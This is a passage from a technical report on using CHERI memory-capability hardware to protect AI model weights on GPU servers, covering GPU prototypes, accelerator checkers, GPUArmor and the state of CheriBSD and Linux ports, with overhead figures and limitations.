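Naylor and colleagues, at Cambridge, added CHERI to SIMTight, an open-source GPU design. The main obstacle was the size of the registers, because CHERI widens them and every GPU thread has its own. NVIDIA's GA100 chip, for example, has 128 cores (streaming multiprocessors) that each run up to 64 groups of 32 threads, for a maximum of 262,144 threads. The designers of GPUShield, an earlier protection scheme, had ruled out wider registers for this reason.

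SIMTight uses 32-bit addresses, so a capability takes 64 bits plus a one-bit tag. Each 32-bit register therefore needs 33 more bits, an increase of 103%. A single core with 2,048 threads and 32 registers per thread would need 264 KB of fast on-chip memory in addition to the 256 KB it already has.

#### How the bounds compress

The 32 threads in a group, called a warp, run the same instruction at the same time on different data. Suppose they are reading an array of 4-byte numbers that starts at address 100,000. Thread 0 holds a capability with address 100,000, thread 1 has 100,004, and so on up to thread 31 with 100,124. All 32 capabilities have the same bounds and permissions because they point into the same array.

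SIMTight could already store a regular series of numbers as a starting value and a step, such as 100,000 and 4. Naylor and colleagues added a separate compressed store for the metadata, the other 33 bits of each capability. If all 32 threads in a warp have the same metadata, the core keeps one copy, which takes 33 bits plus some bookkeeping instead of 1,056 bits. If the metadata differs, the core stores it in full in a pool of registers that also holds ordinary values that do not compress.

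Sometimes some threads in a warp hold a capability in a register while the others hold plain numbers, whose metadata is always empty. The core then keeps one copy of the metadata and one bit per thread to mark which threads it applies to. With this addition, only one of the 14 test programs needed to store metadata in full. In that program, some threads read from one array and some from another. The compiler had merged the two reads into one, so threads in the same warp held capabilities with different bounds. Naylor and colleagues suggest turning off that optimisation for GPUs.

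#### Results

| One GPU core on an FPGA | Without CHERI | CHERI, not optimised | CHERI, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic blocks | 126,753 | 166,796 (+32%) | 149,356 (+18%) |
| On-chip memory, kilobits | 2,156 | 4,399 (+104%) | 2,394 (+11%) |
| Clock speed, MHz | 180 | 181 | 180 |

For the registers alone, the storage overhead fell from 103% to 14%, but the two percentages have different bases. The 103% is relative to ordinary, uncompressed registers, while the 14% is relative to a register file that already compresses its normal contents. The figures for total on-chip memory have the same base, so they are easier to compare.

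The lower figure of 7% in the paper's abstract is a forecast. None of the 14 programs kept capabilities in more than half of its registers, so designers could halve the metadata storage if the compiler enforced that limit. Naylor and colleagues estimate that registers make up less than half of the on-chip memory in a complete GPU, which would bring the overall overhead below 3.5%. With the 14% they measured, the overall overhead would be below 7%.

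Optimisation cut the extra logic needed for capabilities by 44%. GPU programs check bounds constantly but rarely set them, and setting bounds takes a much larger circuit (287 logic blocks, compared with 25 for a check). The optimised core therefore has one shared circuit for setting bounds, while each of its 32 execution lanes has its own circuit for checking them. The remaining extra logic is about 700 logic blocks per lane, slightly more than a multiplier would add.

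The programs took 1.6% longer to run on average, a smaller slowdown than most pure-capability programs have on a CPU. GPU compilers merge most functions into one, so GPU programs save few pointers on the stack, and they rarely follow chains of pointers through memory. The test programs only needed recompiling, but Naylor and colleagues made small changes to the library that sets up the programs' buffers.

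They also translated the same programs into Rust, which checks bounds in software. The Rust versions took 46% longer on average than the originals, and the bounds checks accounted for 34%. In CUDA-style code, each thread calculates its own position in an array from its thread number, and the compiler usually can't prove that the position is in range, so it can't remove the check. The developers of Futhark, a language in which programmers write operations on whole arrays, reported a lower average overhead of 6% for bounds checks on GPUs. However, existing CUDA programs would have to be rewritten to use Futhark.

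The prototype is a single 32-bit core on an FPGA, without caches, and is not part of a complete GPU. Naylor and colleagues considered only attacks that use out-of-bounds accesses, and left use-after-free and compartments for later. The optimised design also fixes the bounds on a program's code when the program starts, so it cannot move between compartments with different code bounds while it runs.

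### CapChecker: checking an accelerator from outside

Only the GPU's manufacturer can change its cores. Cheng and colleagues left the accelerator as it was and put a checker, called CapChecker, between it and main memory. Suppose an accelerator multiplies matrix A by matrix B and writes the result to C:

1. The driver, which runs on a CHERI CPU, allocates a buffer for each matrix and gets a capability to each one.
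2. It sends the three capabilities to CapChecker over a connection that the accelerator cannot use. CapChecker confirms that their tags are set and stores them in a table, with a job number and a buffer number.
3. When the accelerator asks to read part of A, CapChecker looks up the capability for that job and buffer and checks the address and the permissions. It either passes the request to memory or blocks it and alerts the CPU.
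4. When the accelerator writes to C, CapChecker clears the tags on that memory, so the accelerator cannot forge a capability.
5. When the job ends, the driver removes the three entries and frees the buffers.

CapChecker must identify the buffer for each memory access. Some accelerators have a separate connection for each buffer, which identifies it. For the rest, the driver puts the buffer's number in the top 8 bits of the address. An attacker who controls the accelerator's calculations may be able to change those bits and reach another buffer belonging to the same job, but not one belonging to a different job.

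Cheng and colleagues used an automatic design tool to turn 19 benchmark programs into accelerators, then tested CapChecker with them on an FPGA design. The average slowdown was 1.4%. The largest was 30%, from 3,863 to 5,020 clock cycles, on a job so short that even a small delay was a large share of its running time. CapChecker increased the circuit's area by about 15%. To assess security, they mainly went through a standard list of memory weaknesses and judged which ones the design would stop. They also saw buffer overflows in most of the accelerators when they supplied particular test data.

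CapChecker's design excludes GPUs and Google's TPUs, which manage memory dynamically. *Towards Heterogeneous CHERI Compartmentalization* (Cheng, 2026), a set of slides from April 2026, still lists dynamic memory management as future work. The prototype's table also holds only 256 capabilities. A model with 1,000 tensors in separate buffers would not fit, and new jobs would have to wait for free entries. The tensors would fit if they shared one large buffer, but then CapChecker could not stop an overflow from one tensor into the next.

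Cheng and colleagues also trust the driver and the operating system. This is a serious limitation on a GPU host, since NVIDIA's driver has had memory errors. CHERI could reduce the damage from a compromised driver if the driver held only narrow capabilities. Because CapChecker accepts only capabilities with valid tags, an attacker who took over the driver could give the GPU access only to memory that the driver could already reach.

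### All-Caps: capabilities for untrusted devices

A GPU with CHERI built in enforces the capability rules itself, so one with malicious hardware could set tags arbitrarily. CapChecker does not require a trusted device, but its table can fill up, and the device cannot pass its access to another device.

GPUs in datacenters exchange data directly with each other, read from storage and let network cards read their memory, often without involving the CPU. In *How Flexible is CXL's Memory Protection?*, Stark, Markettos and Moore examine CXL, a newer standard that lets processors and devices share memory. Under CXL, a host can use at most 16 regions of a shared memory device, so each region tends to be hundreds of megabytes or more. CXL's rules also assume that hosts and devices are trustworthy. Cloud providers cannot always assume this. Amazon, for example, gives customers whole GPUs and control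 of the GPU drivers.

Their proposed solution draws on macaroons, a type of access token that Google designed for the web. For example, a memory controller might issue a token for reading a 1 GB region and sign it by hashing the region's description with a secret key. To let a network card read only the first 4,096 bytes, the GPU that receives the token adds this restriction, hashes it together with the old signature to get a new one, and passes on the token with only the new signature. The network card cannot remove the restriction because it cannot recover the old signature from the new one. When the card uses the token, the controller recalculates the signature from its key and checks that it matches the token's.

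*All-Caps!* (Stark, Markettos and Moore, 2026) presents a hardware design based on this idea. Devices can store and copy any number of tokens, and each token refers to one key in a short list. Deleting a key cancels all the tokens that depend on it, so revocation does not require searching memory for copies, as it does in CHERI. According to the slides, the design works, with support in the operating system, hardware and peripherals, and reaches "maximum throughput", but they give no measurements, so the overhead of the cryptography is unclear. All-Caps could prevent a malicious network card without a token from reading the weights, but not a malicious GPU, which needs the weights to run the model.

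### GPUArmor and other GPU protection schemes

*GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme proposed by NVIDIA researchers that keeps ordinary 64-bit pointers. A table records the start and size of every allocation. Each allocation also gets a random 7-bit tag, which fits in the unused top bits of a pointer. Unlike CHERI's validity tag, this tag does not prevent pointers from being forged. The compiler traces each memory access back to the pointer it came from and inserts instructions that check the access against the table.

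Reading the table at every access would be slow, so each core keeps the most recent entries in a cache. Ibn Ziad and colleagues studied 28 programs that NVIDIA uses to guide its chip designs. Some had over 1,000 live allocations, but every program used fewer than eight at a time, so a cache with eight entries was enough.

On a simulated GA100, GPUArmor slowed these programs by an average of 2.3%. The baseline runs also contain the new instructions but treat them as doing nothing, so this figure leaves out the overhead of adding them to the program. Ibn Ziad and colleagues put that overhead at less than 5% and call it negligible.

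GPUArmor's protection is partly probabilistic. For 55.5% of the checks on main GPU memory, the compiler found the true start of the allocation, and the check catches every access outside that allocation. Another 36% get somewhat weaker protection. The remaining 8.5% rely on the tag alone. With 126 usable tags, a bad access to another live allocation has a 1-in-126 chance of passing, which is poor protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

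| Scheme | How it limits accesses | Use-after-free | Slowdown | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI-SIMT | Bounds in an unforgeable pointer | Not tested | 1.6% | One core on an FPGA |
| GPUArmor | Table of bounds, random tags | Nearly always caught | 2.3% | Simulator |
| GPUShield | Table of bounds, index in the pointer | Not covered | 0.8% | Simulator |
| LAK | Random tags on memory | Nearly always caught | 10% | Simulator |
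| cuCatch | Table of bounds, software only | Nearly always caught | 29% | Simulator |

The slowdowns for LAK and cuCatch come from Ibn Ziad and colleagues' simulations, and Naylor and colleagues report the one for GPUShield. The schemes ran different programs, so small differences between their slowdowns mean little. GPUShield's slowdown is low, but an attacker who overwrites a pointer can change its index and so choose a different set of bounds. GPUShield also covers at most 128 allocations on recent processors.

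NVIDIA could adopt GPUArmor more easily than CHERI. Pointers keep their size, so existing conventions for passing data between the host and the GPU still work, and the host doesn't need a CHERI CPU. Programs can run without recompiling, with weaker protection and a 2.2% slowdown in the same simulations. However, GPUArmor is a research proposal, and like CHERI, it has difficulty with memory pools that a program divides up itself.

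### What carries over to a commercial accelerator

A datacenter GPU keeps a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory, which consists of chips stacked next to the processor in the same package. None of the CHERI prototypes had this kind of memory.

The finding that capabilities in a warp compress well seems the most likely to carry over to other GPUs. They compress well because of the way people write GPU programs, and the test core had the same number of warps and threads as a core in the GA100. Ibn Ziad and colleagues also found that real programs use fewer than eight allocations at a time, and threads that use few allocations should hold few different sets of bounds. The storage overhead is less certain. A 64-bit GPU would need 128-bit capabilities, and SIMTight already had register compression, which a manufacturer would have to add to a design that lacked it.

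The extra logic would probably be a smaller share of a commercial core, because commercial cores have many features that SIMTight lacks. Similarly, capability checks added much less to Arm's large Morello CPU cores than to small academic ones.

Tags should also add little overhead. A GPU with 80 GB of memory would need about 0.6 GB for tags, the same share as on a CPU host. CHERI processors have a tag cache that can record compactly that a whole region holds no capabilities. Weights are plain numbers, not capabilities, so reading them should cause little extra traffic. However, the prototype used one module of ordinary memory, and nobody has tested whether a tag cache could keep up with stacked memory, which is far faster.

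Memory shared between GPUs is also untested. Large models are spread across several GPUs that read and write one another's memory. The links between these GPUs would have to carry tags with the data or clear the tags on arrival, as Morello does for its accelerators. Clearing tags would not affect weights or intermediate results, but a GPU program could no longer send a working pointer to another GPU.

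CapChecker's results are weaker evidence about GPUs. It checks traffic between an accelerator and the memory it shares with the CPU, whereas a GPU program reads the weights from the GPU's own memory. A checker on the host could therefore check access to the weights only while the GPU copied them in. Nobody has built such a checker for a GPU, but it might still be useful during that copy. A loader may need only a few staging buffers, whose entries would fit easily in a 256-entry table, and the checker could then stop the GPU from reading anything else in the same pages.

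Protection inside the GPU would matter more if operators kept the weights encrypted until they reached the accelerator, as the draft SL5 standard proposes. Errors in GPU programs would then be one of the few ways to reach readable weights on the server. Bounds checks would stop another program on the same GPU from reading the weights by overflowing its own buffers. As on the host, the checks would not stop an attacker who took control of the program that legitimately holds the weights.

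## Porting operating systems to pure-capability and hybrid code

A CHERI processor enforces the bounds that software sets. If an operating system gives every program one capability to all of its memory, the hardware checks protect almost nothing. The protection that a GPU host gets from CHERI therefore depends on how thoroughly developers have converted its operating system. The Cambridge and SRI team has spent more than a decade converting FreeBSD. GPU servers generally run Linux, where the work started later and is much less complete.

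### Hybrid code and the default data capability

Programmers can compile C and C++ for CHERI in two ways. In pure-capability code, every pointer is a capability, including those the programmer never sees, such as return addresses. In hybrid code, a pointer is a capability only if the programmer marks it with the keyword `__capability`, and other pointers remain 64-bit integers.

The processor needs a capability for every memory access. When hybrid code uses an integer address, the processor checks that address against the bounds in a register called the default data capability. An old program normally starts with a default capability that covers its whole address space, so the check rejects only addresses that the program could not have used anyway. Edge (2025) reports in *CHERI with a Linux on top*, an account of a talk by Carl Shaw of Codasip, that existing code runs on a CHERI system but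 does not benefit from CHERI's protections.

Pure-capability programs on CheriBSD run under an interface called CheriABI, which leaves the default data capability empty. Any ordinary load or store therefore causes an exception, so all access has to go through an explicit capability with its own bounds (Davis, Watson and colleagues, *CheriABI*, 2019).

The monotonicity theorem holds for both pure-capability and hybrid code. But if the default capability is wide, the starting set R(s) already includes every address in the process, so the theorem doesn't limit which of those addresses an attacker can reach.

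### An example with one old library

Suppose the operator of a GPU host has recompiled the inference server as pure-capability code. The kernel is hybrid, as in Arm's Linux for Morello. One library, which decodes images that users attach to prompts, exists only as an old compiled binary.

The server cannot load this library into its own process. The library uses 8-byte pointers, and its first ordinary memory load would fail because the process's default capability is empty. The operator therefore runs the library in a separate legacy process and sends the images there.

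The bounds check stops an over-read in the server's request parser. The same over-read succeeds in the image process because the default capability covers both the library's buffer, at addresses 100,000 to 104,095, and a key at 104,096. An attacker can take over this process just as they could on an ordinary server.

The operator could narrow the default capability to a 16 MB region that holds the library's data. An over-read would then fail at the edge of the region but could still leak a key inside it. According to Arm's documentation of April 2024, the Morello Linux kernel does not check the `read()` and `write()` calls of hybrid programs against the default capability, so the attacker could also use `write()` to send bytes from outside the region to a file or a network connection. CheriBSD turns an old program's addresses into capabilities derived from the program's default capability,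 so a narrow region should give better protection there.

The kernel is the larger gap in protection. In a hybrid kernel, the pointers that programs pass in are capabilities, but the kernel's pointers to its own memory are integers. An overflow in a network driver can therefore overwrite a neighbouring function pointer, as it could without CHERI. An attacker who gains control of the kernel this way can read the weights in the page cache or edit the page tables, despite the parser's bounds. Li and colleagues' count of the Linux kernel flaws that CHERI would stop applies only to a kernel whose own pointers are capabilities.

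### CheriBSD

CheriBSD's developers began with a hybrid kernel and pure-capability programs, and later made the kernel pure-capability as well. For the first step, Davis and colleagues added 26 and changed 146 of the 683 source files in their test kernels, together about a quarter of the total. In the full kernel source, they changed about 750 files.

Ordinary programs needed far fewer changes. Watson, Moore and colleagues (2019) report in *CHERI* that about 200 of the roughly 20,000 files in FreeBSD's own programs and libraries changed, affecting 34 of 824 programs and 28 of 130 libraries. Pure-capability code passed 90% of FreeBSD's tests, and ordinary code passed 91%. The KDE desktop, which Edge also mentions, needed changes to 0.02% of its code.

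The most common reason for a change was code that treats a pointer as an integer. Other code assumed that a pointer takes 8 bytes or can start at any address. Berkeley DB, a small database library, aligns the data it stores to only two bytes. A capability stored this way loses its tag, because tags exist only for aligned 16-byte units. Davis and colleagues replaced the library where FreeBSD had used it to hold tables in memory.

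Compressed bounds caused a problem for mapping large files such as model weights. In the compressed format that Davis and colleagues had adopted by 2019, the bounds of large regions had only 10 bits of precision, about one part in a thousand. A program mapping a 5 GB weight file would need to round the size to a multiple of several megabytes. The 2019 version refused requests that were not suitably rounded, so a model loader would have had to do the rounding itself.

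#### Packages and upkeep

CheriBSD offers about 10,000 third-party packages in pure-capability form and more in hybrid form. OSNews gives the hybrid figure as more than 260,000, but that must be a mistake, because the whole FreeBSD collection has just over 30,000 according to CheriBSD's *Third-party packages*. The writer probably meant 26,000, in which case more than half of the packages available on CheriBSD still have no pure-capability version.

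A package that compiles may still malfunction or be unsafe. CheriBSD's *Limitations of packages* warns that many pure-capability packages produce compiler warnings nobody has reviewed, and that developers have tested only a limited set. Chromium, a browser that parses a great deal of untrusted data, is still a hybrid package in CheriBSD 26.07, released in July 2026.

The same release notes describe library compartments as "neither complete nor intended to be secure". In AdaCore's tests, such a compartment confined a malicious library, but operators should not yet rely on the feature against a real attacker. The release also includes a packet filter and the tracing tool DTrace, which requires the pure-capability kernel. The FreeBSD code in the release dates from May 2025, more than a year earlier, a long gap for a server that needs current security fixes.

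FreeBSD may take over some of this upkeep. A project funded by the British agency Innovate UK aims to merge the most mature parts of CheriBSD into FreeBSD. CHERI Alliance's *New InnovateUK-funded project to merge CHERI support into FreeBSD* schedules the pure-capability kernel first, by March 2026, then pure-capability programs by September. The developers want to ship the result in FreeBSD 16.0, due in December 2027.

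### Why Linux system calls are hard to convert

Programs pass pointers to the kernel in many system calls. In *Morello and the challenges of a capability‐based ABI*, Arm engineer Kevin Brodsky (2020) compared switching to capabilities with the move from 32-bit to 64-bit computing, because every pointer passed between program and kernel changes size.

#### Structures that grow

The `readv()` call reads a file into several buffers at once. The program passes a list of entries, each with a pointer and a length. On an ordinary 64-bit machine, an entry takes 16 bytes. With capabilities, the pointer alone takes 16 bytes, the length takes 8, and the compiler adds 8 bytes of padding to align the next pointer, for a total of 32. A kernel that still expects 16-byte entries would read the first entry's length and padding as the second entry.

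The kernel therefore needs a new definition of every such structure, and it has to keep the old one for old programs. It also needs code to convert between them.

#### The caller's authority

If the kernel takes only the address from a capability, it acts with its own authority again, and the confused deputy problem returns.

The easy solution is to check each capability when a system call arrives, then pass a plain address to the existing kernel code. Davis and colleagues tried this first, and had basic pure-capability programs running after a few months of part-time work. File names were a problem because they have no stated length and end at a zero byte. The checking code has to read the name to find its end, and the kernel later reads it again. Between the two reads, another thread in the program can remove the zero, and the kernel then reads past the bounds.

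Brodsky described the same race and other problems that arise when the kernel stores a pointer for later use. Both teams ended up passing the whole capability through the kernel to the code that reads or writes the program's memory, which meant changing far more code.

#### Pointers stored as integers

Linux code uses the C type `long` almost everywhere for values that may be either numbers or pointers. This works on ordinary 64-bit machines because a `long` and a pointer are both 64 bits. On CHERI, a pointer stored in a `long` loses its bounds and tag, and the first attempt to use it as a pointer fails.

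If code stores a pointer in an integer type that holds only the address, a developer can repair it by changing the type everywhere the code stores or passes the pointer. It is much quicker to build a new capability from the address, using a wide capability that the kernel keeps for this purpose, but the new capability has the same wide bounds unless the developer remembers to narrow them.

The worst case is `ioctl()`, a single system call through which programs send commands to device drivers. Each driver defines its own commands and data, and only the driver's code shows whether a 64-bit field is a number or an address. Brodsky found 593 places in the 2020 kernel source that registered a handler for such commands, not counting drivers outside the kernel source. FreeBSD copies the data for these commands in one central place, whereas Linux leaves the copying to each driver.

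Suppose the command structure that a program passes to a driver through `ioctl()` has a 64-bit field for a buffer's address. A pure-capability program holds a capability to the 4,096 bytes starting at address 100,000, but the field has room only for the address. The kernel has to make its own capability, and Arm's version of the kernel derives it from one that covers the program's entire address space. If the program gives the length as 4,200, the kernel writes past the end of the buffer, even though both the program and the kernel nominally use capabilities. This problem matters for AI servers because GPU drivers rely heavily on `ioctl()`.

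### PCuABI and Linux on Morello

Arm's pure-capability user ABI (PCuABI) specification defines how Linux programs pass capabilities to the kernel and how the kernel returns them. When a program maps memory, for example, the kernel returns a capability with bounds and permissions.

Arm kept the Linux kernel hybrid. In documentation from January 2023, Brodsky writes that a pure-capability kernel would be more natural and would strengthen the kernel, but calls it "a major undertaking" because Linux so widely represents its own pointers as integers. The hybrid kernel was a starting point that Arm could finish in a realistic time.

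Linux developers already mark every pointer that comes from a program with the label `__user`, so that tools can find kernel code that uses such a pointer directly. This made porting the kernel easier because Arm could redefine the label to make these pointers capabilities, and most kernel code needed no new labels. A few complicated declarations needed manual changes because Linux puts the label on the opposite side of the asterisk from where the compiler expects it.

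By April 2024, Brodsky considered the implementation close to the full specification, with several exceptions:

- Only one kernel configuration was supported, and only some drivers would compile in it.
- Drivers whose structures hold addresses as 64-bit integers still made capabilities from the program's full address space.
- System calls that act on another process generally did not check the capabilities passed to them.

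Few programs are available. *CHERI Roadmap for Linux* (Randal, Almatary and colleagues), a plan by the CHERI Alliance's Linux working group, describes two sets of software for Morello, which are BusyBox, a compact collection of basic tools, and the Debian distribution. Users can build simple pure-capability programs on Debian, but the distribution itself still runs as ordinary Arm code, so most of the software on a Morello board running Debian runs without capability protection.

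The group also lists work that a server would need. The plan is a living document, so some items may have moved on:

| Component | Why a GPU host needs it | State in the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Use-after-free protection | Stops many kernel and program flaws | No feasibility study for Linux |
| Containers | Separate customers' or teams' software | Need a Go compiler that supports CHERI |
| UEFI firmware | Starts most servers | No CHERI work yet |
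| KVM virtual machines | Separate tenants more strongly | Early work, ordinary guests only |
| Remote direct memory access | Moves data between servers without the CPU | Effect on tags needs analysis |

The entry on use-after-free protection is the most serious, since use-after-free was the commonest fault in Li and colleagues' count of Linux kernel flaws.

### Linux on CHERI RISC-V

Huawei produced the first Linux with a pure-capability kernel for RISC-V processors with memory management, as a proof of concept. Randal and colleagues advise against building on it, partly for legal and policy reasons. They also object that the code often builds capabilities from integers without setting suitable bounds. For example, when a program maps memory, a wrapper inside the program sets the bounds instead of the kernel. The program must therefore have the wider access from which the wrapper makes the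 narrow capability, and an attacker who controls the program could presumably use that access. Randal and colleagues conclude that the protections are effectively lost.

Codasip started again from Arm's hybrid kernel and wrote a pure-capability version. Shaw (2025) reported in the April talk *CHERI Linux* that it compiled with nearly every option enabled. It passed two thirds of the standard kernel tests. Several important features were wholly or partly disabled, including virtual machines, loadable modules, server firmware support and InfiniBand, a network that many GPU clusters use. NVIDIA's driver normally loads as a module, so the gap in module support alone would have kept it off such a system.

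In August 2025 the developers ran Linux 6.16 with every kernel pointer a capability, and Edge reports that networking and PCIe, the connection that GPUs use, were working. The user programs were still a small set built on musl, a compact C library, rather than the GNU library that most server distributions use. Shaw said the team wanted to get basic functions working before turning to the more advanced security work.

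Some kernel code must still create capabilities from addresses, for example when it converts between physical and virtual addresses. Shaw says the team tries to keep the bounds on these capabilities as small as possible. The value of converting the kernel to use capabilities depends on how often the team succeeds. Counting the kernel pointers that are capabilities would not measure this.

The Capable Hub, a British non-profit that helps maintain CHERI software, reported on its January 2026 status page, *Linux*, that the RISC-V version was at kernel 6.18, released two months earlier. This kernel ran some old programs but lacked a number of driver commands for them. Murray's March talk, *The Capable Hub* (2026), described automatic tests that load Linux onto an FPGA board and check that it reaches a prompt. None of this work yet resembles a production server.

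| | CheriBSD, July 2026 | Morello Linux, January 2026 | RISC-V Linux, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | FreeBSD of May 2025 | Linux 6.7, January 2024 | Linux 6.18, November 2025 |
| Kernel | Pure-capability or hybrid | Hybrid | Pure-capability |
| Pure-capability programs | About 10,000 packages | BusyBox and simple programs | Small embedded system |
| Old programs | Run | Run | Some run |
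| Use-after-free protection for programs | Yes | No | Not an initial goal |

### What mainline Linux has accepted

Server distributions take their kernels from mainline Linux, the version that Linus Torvalds releases. Mainline appears not to support CHERI as of late 2026. Both CHERI kernels were separate forks in January, and no merge seems to have been announced since. Developers may have contributed small clean-ups that also help CHERI, but these would not let a mainline kernel run pure-capability programs.

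Edge reports that CHERI support for LLVM, the compiler that CHERI Linux uses, was the first part of the work to start going upstream, and that Shaw expected some of it in LLVM 22. Merging the kernel changes upstream would depend on that compiler support.

Arm told the kernel's maintainers about its plans early. Frascino (2022), also of Arm, sent them an update in September 2022, almost two years after the work began. When Brodsky published the PCuABI documentation, the kernel developer Arnd Bergmann welcomed it, but expected people to keep raising the question of which data types an eventual mainline version should use. That choice affects code throughout the kernel, including code whose developers have no interest in CHERI.

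Randal and colleagues say that a merge will need widely available CHERI hardware, and maintainers have good reason to refuse code for processors that few people can buy. Manufacturers, however, have little reason to build a server processor that mainline Linux does not support. In *CHERI Adoption Programme*, an interim study for the British government, Finney (2026) lists both Linux-capable chips and the Linux software around them among the five main obstacles, and recent Linux work among the five main advances. The RISC-V standard, whose timetable is covered in the forecasts, would at least give maintainers a fixed design to support.

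### The labour of the two ports

By April 2025, the RISC-V Linux port had changed 4,133 files, adding 115,253 lines and removing 17,312. That is more than five times the number of files changed in CheriBSD's 2019 kernel, which was about 750.

The comparison exaggerates how much harder Linux is to port. CheriBSD's figure is for a hybrid kernel, while Linux's is for a pure-capability one, which needs changes to far more pointers. Codasip also compiled nearly all of Linux's options and started from Arm's code, so the total presumably includes Arm's changes. The average is about 28 added lines per file, which suggests many small repairs rather than a rewrite. However, many of those files belong to different maintainers, who would each have to accept the changes.

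The CheriBSD team also had to work out the design. Watson and colleagues put the funding for their first eight years at about $26 million from DARPA, £5.6 million from a British research council and £750,000 from industry. The money paid for processors, compilers and proofs as well as the operating system, so the total is an upper limit on the cost of the port. Linux developers can reuse the resulting compiler, many of the package patches and the solutions to problems such as file names. Randal and colleagues therefore expect later ports to take much less work.

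Linux has features that FreeBSD lacks or handles differently, such as eBPF, which lets users load small programs into a running kernel for monitoring and networking. The eBPF compiler does not support capabilities, and a port would have to keep existing eBPF programs working.

Arm's hybrid port took about three and a half years, from late 2020 to April 2024, to become nearly complete, and it left the kernel's own pointers unprotected. In January 2026 the fork was still based on a kernel released two years earlier. An operator who used it on a GPU host would need to backport two years of security fixes or leave known flaws unpatched to gain the port's protection against undiscovered ones.

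### Whether a hybrid host is worth deploying

Watson and colleagues present hybrid code as a way to adopt CHERI in stages. An operator can recompile the programs that strangers can reach and leave the rest for later. Old software keeps running, and developers can repair one component at a time on a working machine. PCuABI also protects a recompiled program at the kernel boundary, since the kernel uses the program's capability for most requests.

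Critics can point out that a hybrid host leaves the most powerful code on the machine unprotected. Repeating the earlier calculation for a three-stage attack with CHERI protecting only the first stage (the inference server) can show how much this matters.

| Chance of finding each flaw | No CHERI | Only the inference server converted | All three stages converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 11% | 2% |
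| 30% | 92% | 62% | 28% |
| 80% | over 99% | 99% | 98% |

Converting only the server cuts the risk from a weak attacker by more than half, so it is a reasonable first step for a company worried about criminals. In this simple model, converting either the server or everything changes almost nothing for an attacker of the kind SL5 describes. The choice matters most in the middle row. The figures assume that the attacker comes in through the server, but an attacker who reaches the old image library avoids the converted code altogether.

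The charge that CHERI gives false assurance is strongest when people count a host as protected because its processor supports CHERI, since a machine that runs only old binaries can have the same processor. Shaw recommends against mixing integer pointers and capabilities within one program. Randal and colleagues would prefer to eventually drop hybrid kernels, because the extra annotations and conversions are a burden to maintain.

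A pure-capability kernel can also give false assurance. Huawei's port used capabilities throughout, but Randal and colleagues judged its protection ineffectual because so many of the capabilities had bounds that were too wide. An operator would learn more from testing what each process can reach than from knowing the compilation mode. CheriBSD has a test suite that checks the bounds programs receive at start-up and how system calls treat their capabilities. The Linux working group plans to adapt it.

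## Closed-source GPU drivers and runtimes

Porting Linux and FreeBSD to CHERI required source code, because developers had to recompile every program whose pointers became capabilities and often had to change it first. On a server with NVIDIA GPUs, much of the software that moves weights onto the GPU comes as compiled binaries, which only NVIDIA can recompile for CHERI.

### The layers of NVIDIA's stack

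CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for running general computations on its GPUs. Inference servers such as vLLM use it through PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning framework, and CUDA's libraries load into the server's process. One of them, the user-mode driver, translates requests such as "copy this buffer" into commands for the hardware. This driver remains proprietary, although NVIDIA has published the source of its kernel driver since 2022 (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026, *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*).

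NVIDIA's kernel driver is a set of modules, including one that manages the GPU, one that manages the addresses that CPU and GPU programs share, and one that lets network cards access GPU memory directly. NVIDIA ships these modules in open and proprietary versions, and GPUs from Blackwell onwards work only with the open version. Operators of new GPU servers can therefore read and change the NVIDIA code that runs in their kernel. The libraries in the application's process are the same closed binaries with either version.

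Part of the driver runs on the GPU. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes NVIDIA as saying that a small RISC-V processor on the GPU handles initialisation and management. The processor's firmware is available only as a binary. The host's driver and the firmware exchange messages through a pair of queues, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver*.

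| Layer | Public source? | What it can reach | Work needed for CHERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference server and PyTorch | Yes | Everything in the server's process | Port and recompile |
| CUDA libraries and user-mode driver | No, apart from a few libraries | Everything in the server's process, and the GPU's command queues | NVIDIA must port and recompile |
| Kernel modules | Yes | Kernel memory and the GPU's page tables | Port and recompile, but keep working with the closed libraries |
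| GPU firmware | No | GPU memory, and host memory that the IOMMU allows | None, since it does not run on the host's CPU |
| GPU compiler | Partly | The GPU programs it produces | Port and recompile if it runs inside the server |

An operator can avoid the last row by compiling GPU programs in advance on another machine. The open-source compiler Clang can do the first stage of compilation, but NVIDIA's closed tools produce the final machine code.

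The kernel modules are open source but still hard to port. They have the same `ioctl()` problem that Arm ran into with Linux, because the closed driver will always write the pointers in its command structures as plain 8-byte addresses.

### Why a closed library cannot join a pure-capability process

CUDA's libraries would fail at their first ordinary memory load, as the old image library did in the earlier example, because a pure-capability process has an empty default data capability register. Filling that register would not make them work, because they also lay out data differently from pure-capability code.

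CUDA describes a two-dimensional buffer with a structure that holds a pointer, the row length in bytes, a width and a height. In ordinary 64-bit code, each field takes 8 bytes, so the structure takes 32 and the row length starts at byte 8. In pure-capability code, the pointer takes 16 bytes, so the row length starts at byte 16, and padding brings the total to 48. If a pure-capability server passed this structure to the closed library, the library would read bytes 8 to 15 as the row length, but those bytes hold the capability's compressed bounds and permissions.

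The same mismatch also occurs when the library calls the C library to allocate memory and start threads, because in a pure-capability process those functions return capabilities.

With enough patience, someone could patch one release of the binaries by hand. But NVIDIA requires every part of the driver stack to come from the same release, so an operator using the patched library would have to keep using old kernel modules with known flaws. Avoiding this would require the vendor to build a CHERI version of each release.

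### One buffer copy

Suppose the loader has put 64 MB of weights in a staging buffer and calls the CUDA function `cudaMemcpyAsync()` to copy them to the GPU. Yan and colleagues captured the commands for a copy of this size by pausing the process at the moment it submitted them. Together with their account of the driver, the capture gives the following sequence:

1. When the loader allocated the buffer, the user-mode driver asked the kernel module to make its pages available to the GPU. The module added them to the GPU's page tables.
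2. The loader now gives the user-mode driver a source address, a destination address and a length.
3. The driver writes commands for the copy, including these three numbers, into a block of memory called a pushbuffer.
4. It adds an 8-byte entry to a circular queue, with the location and length of the commands, and advances the queue's counter.
5. It writes the queue's identifier to the GPU's "doorbell", a hardware register that appears as ordinary memory in the process.
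6. The GPU reads the queue entry and the commands, and its copy engine fetches the weights from host memory.
7. The GPU writes an agreed value to memory to show that the copy has finished.

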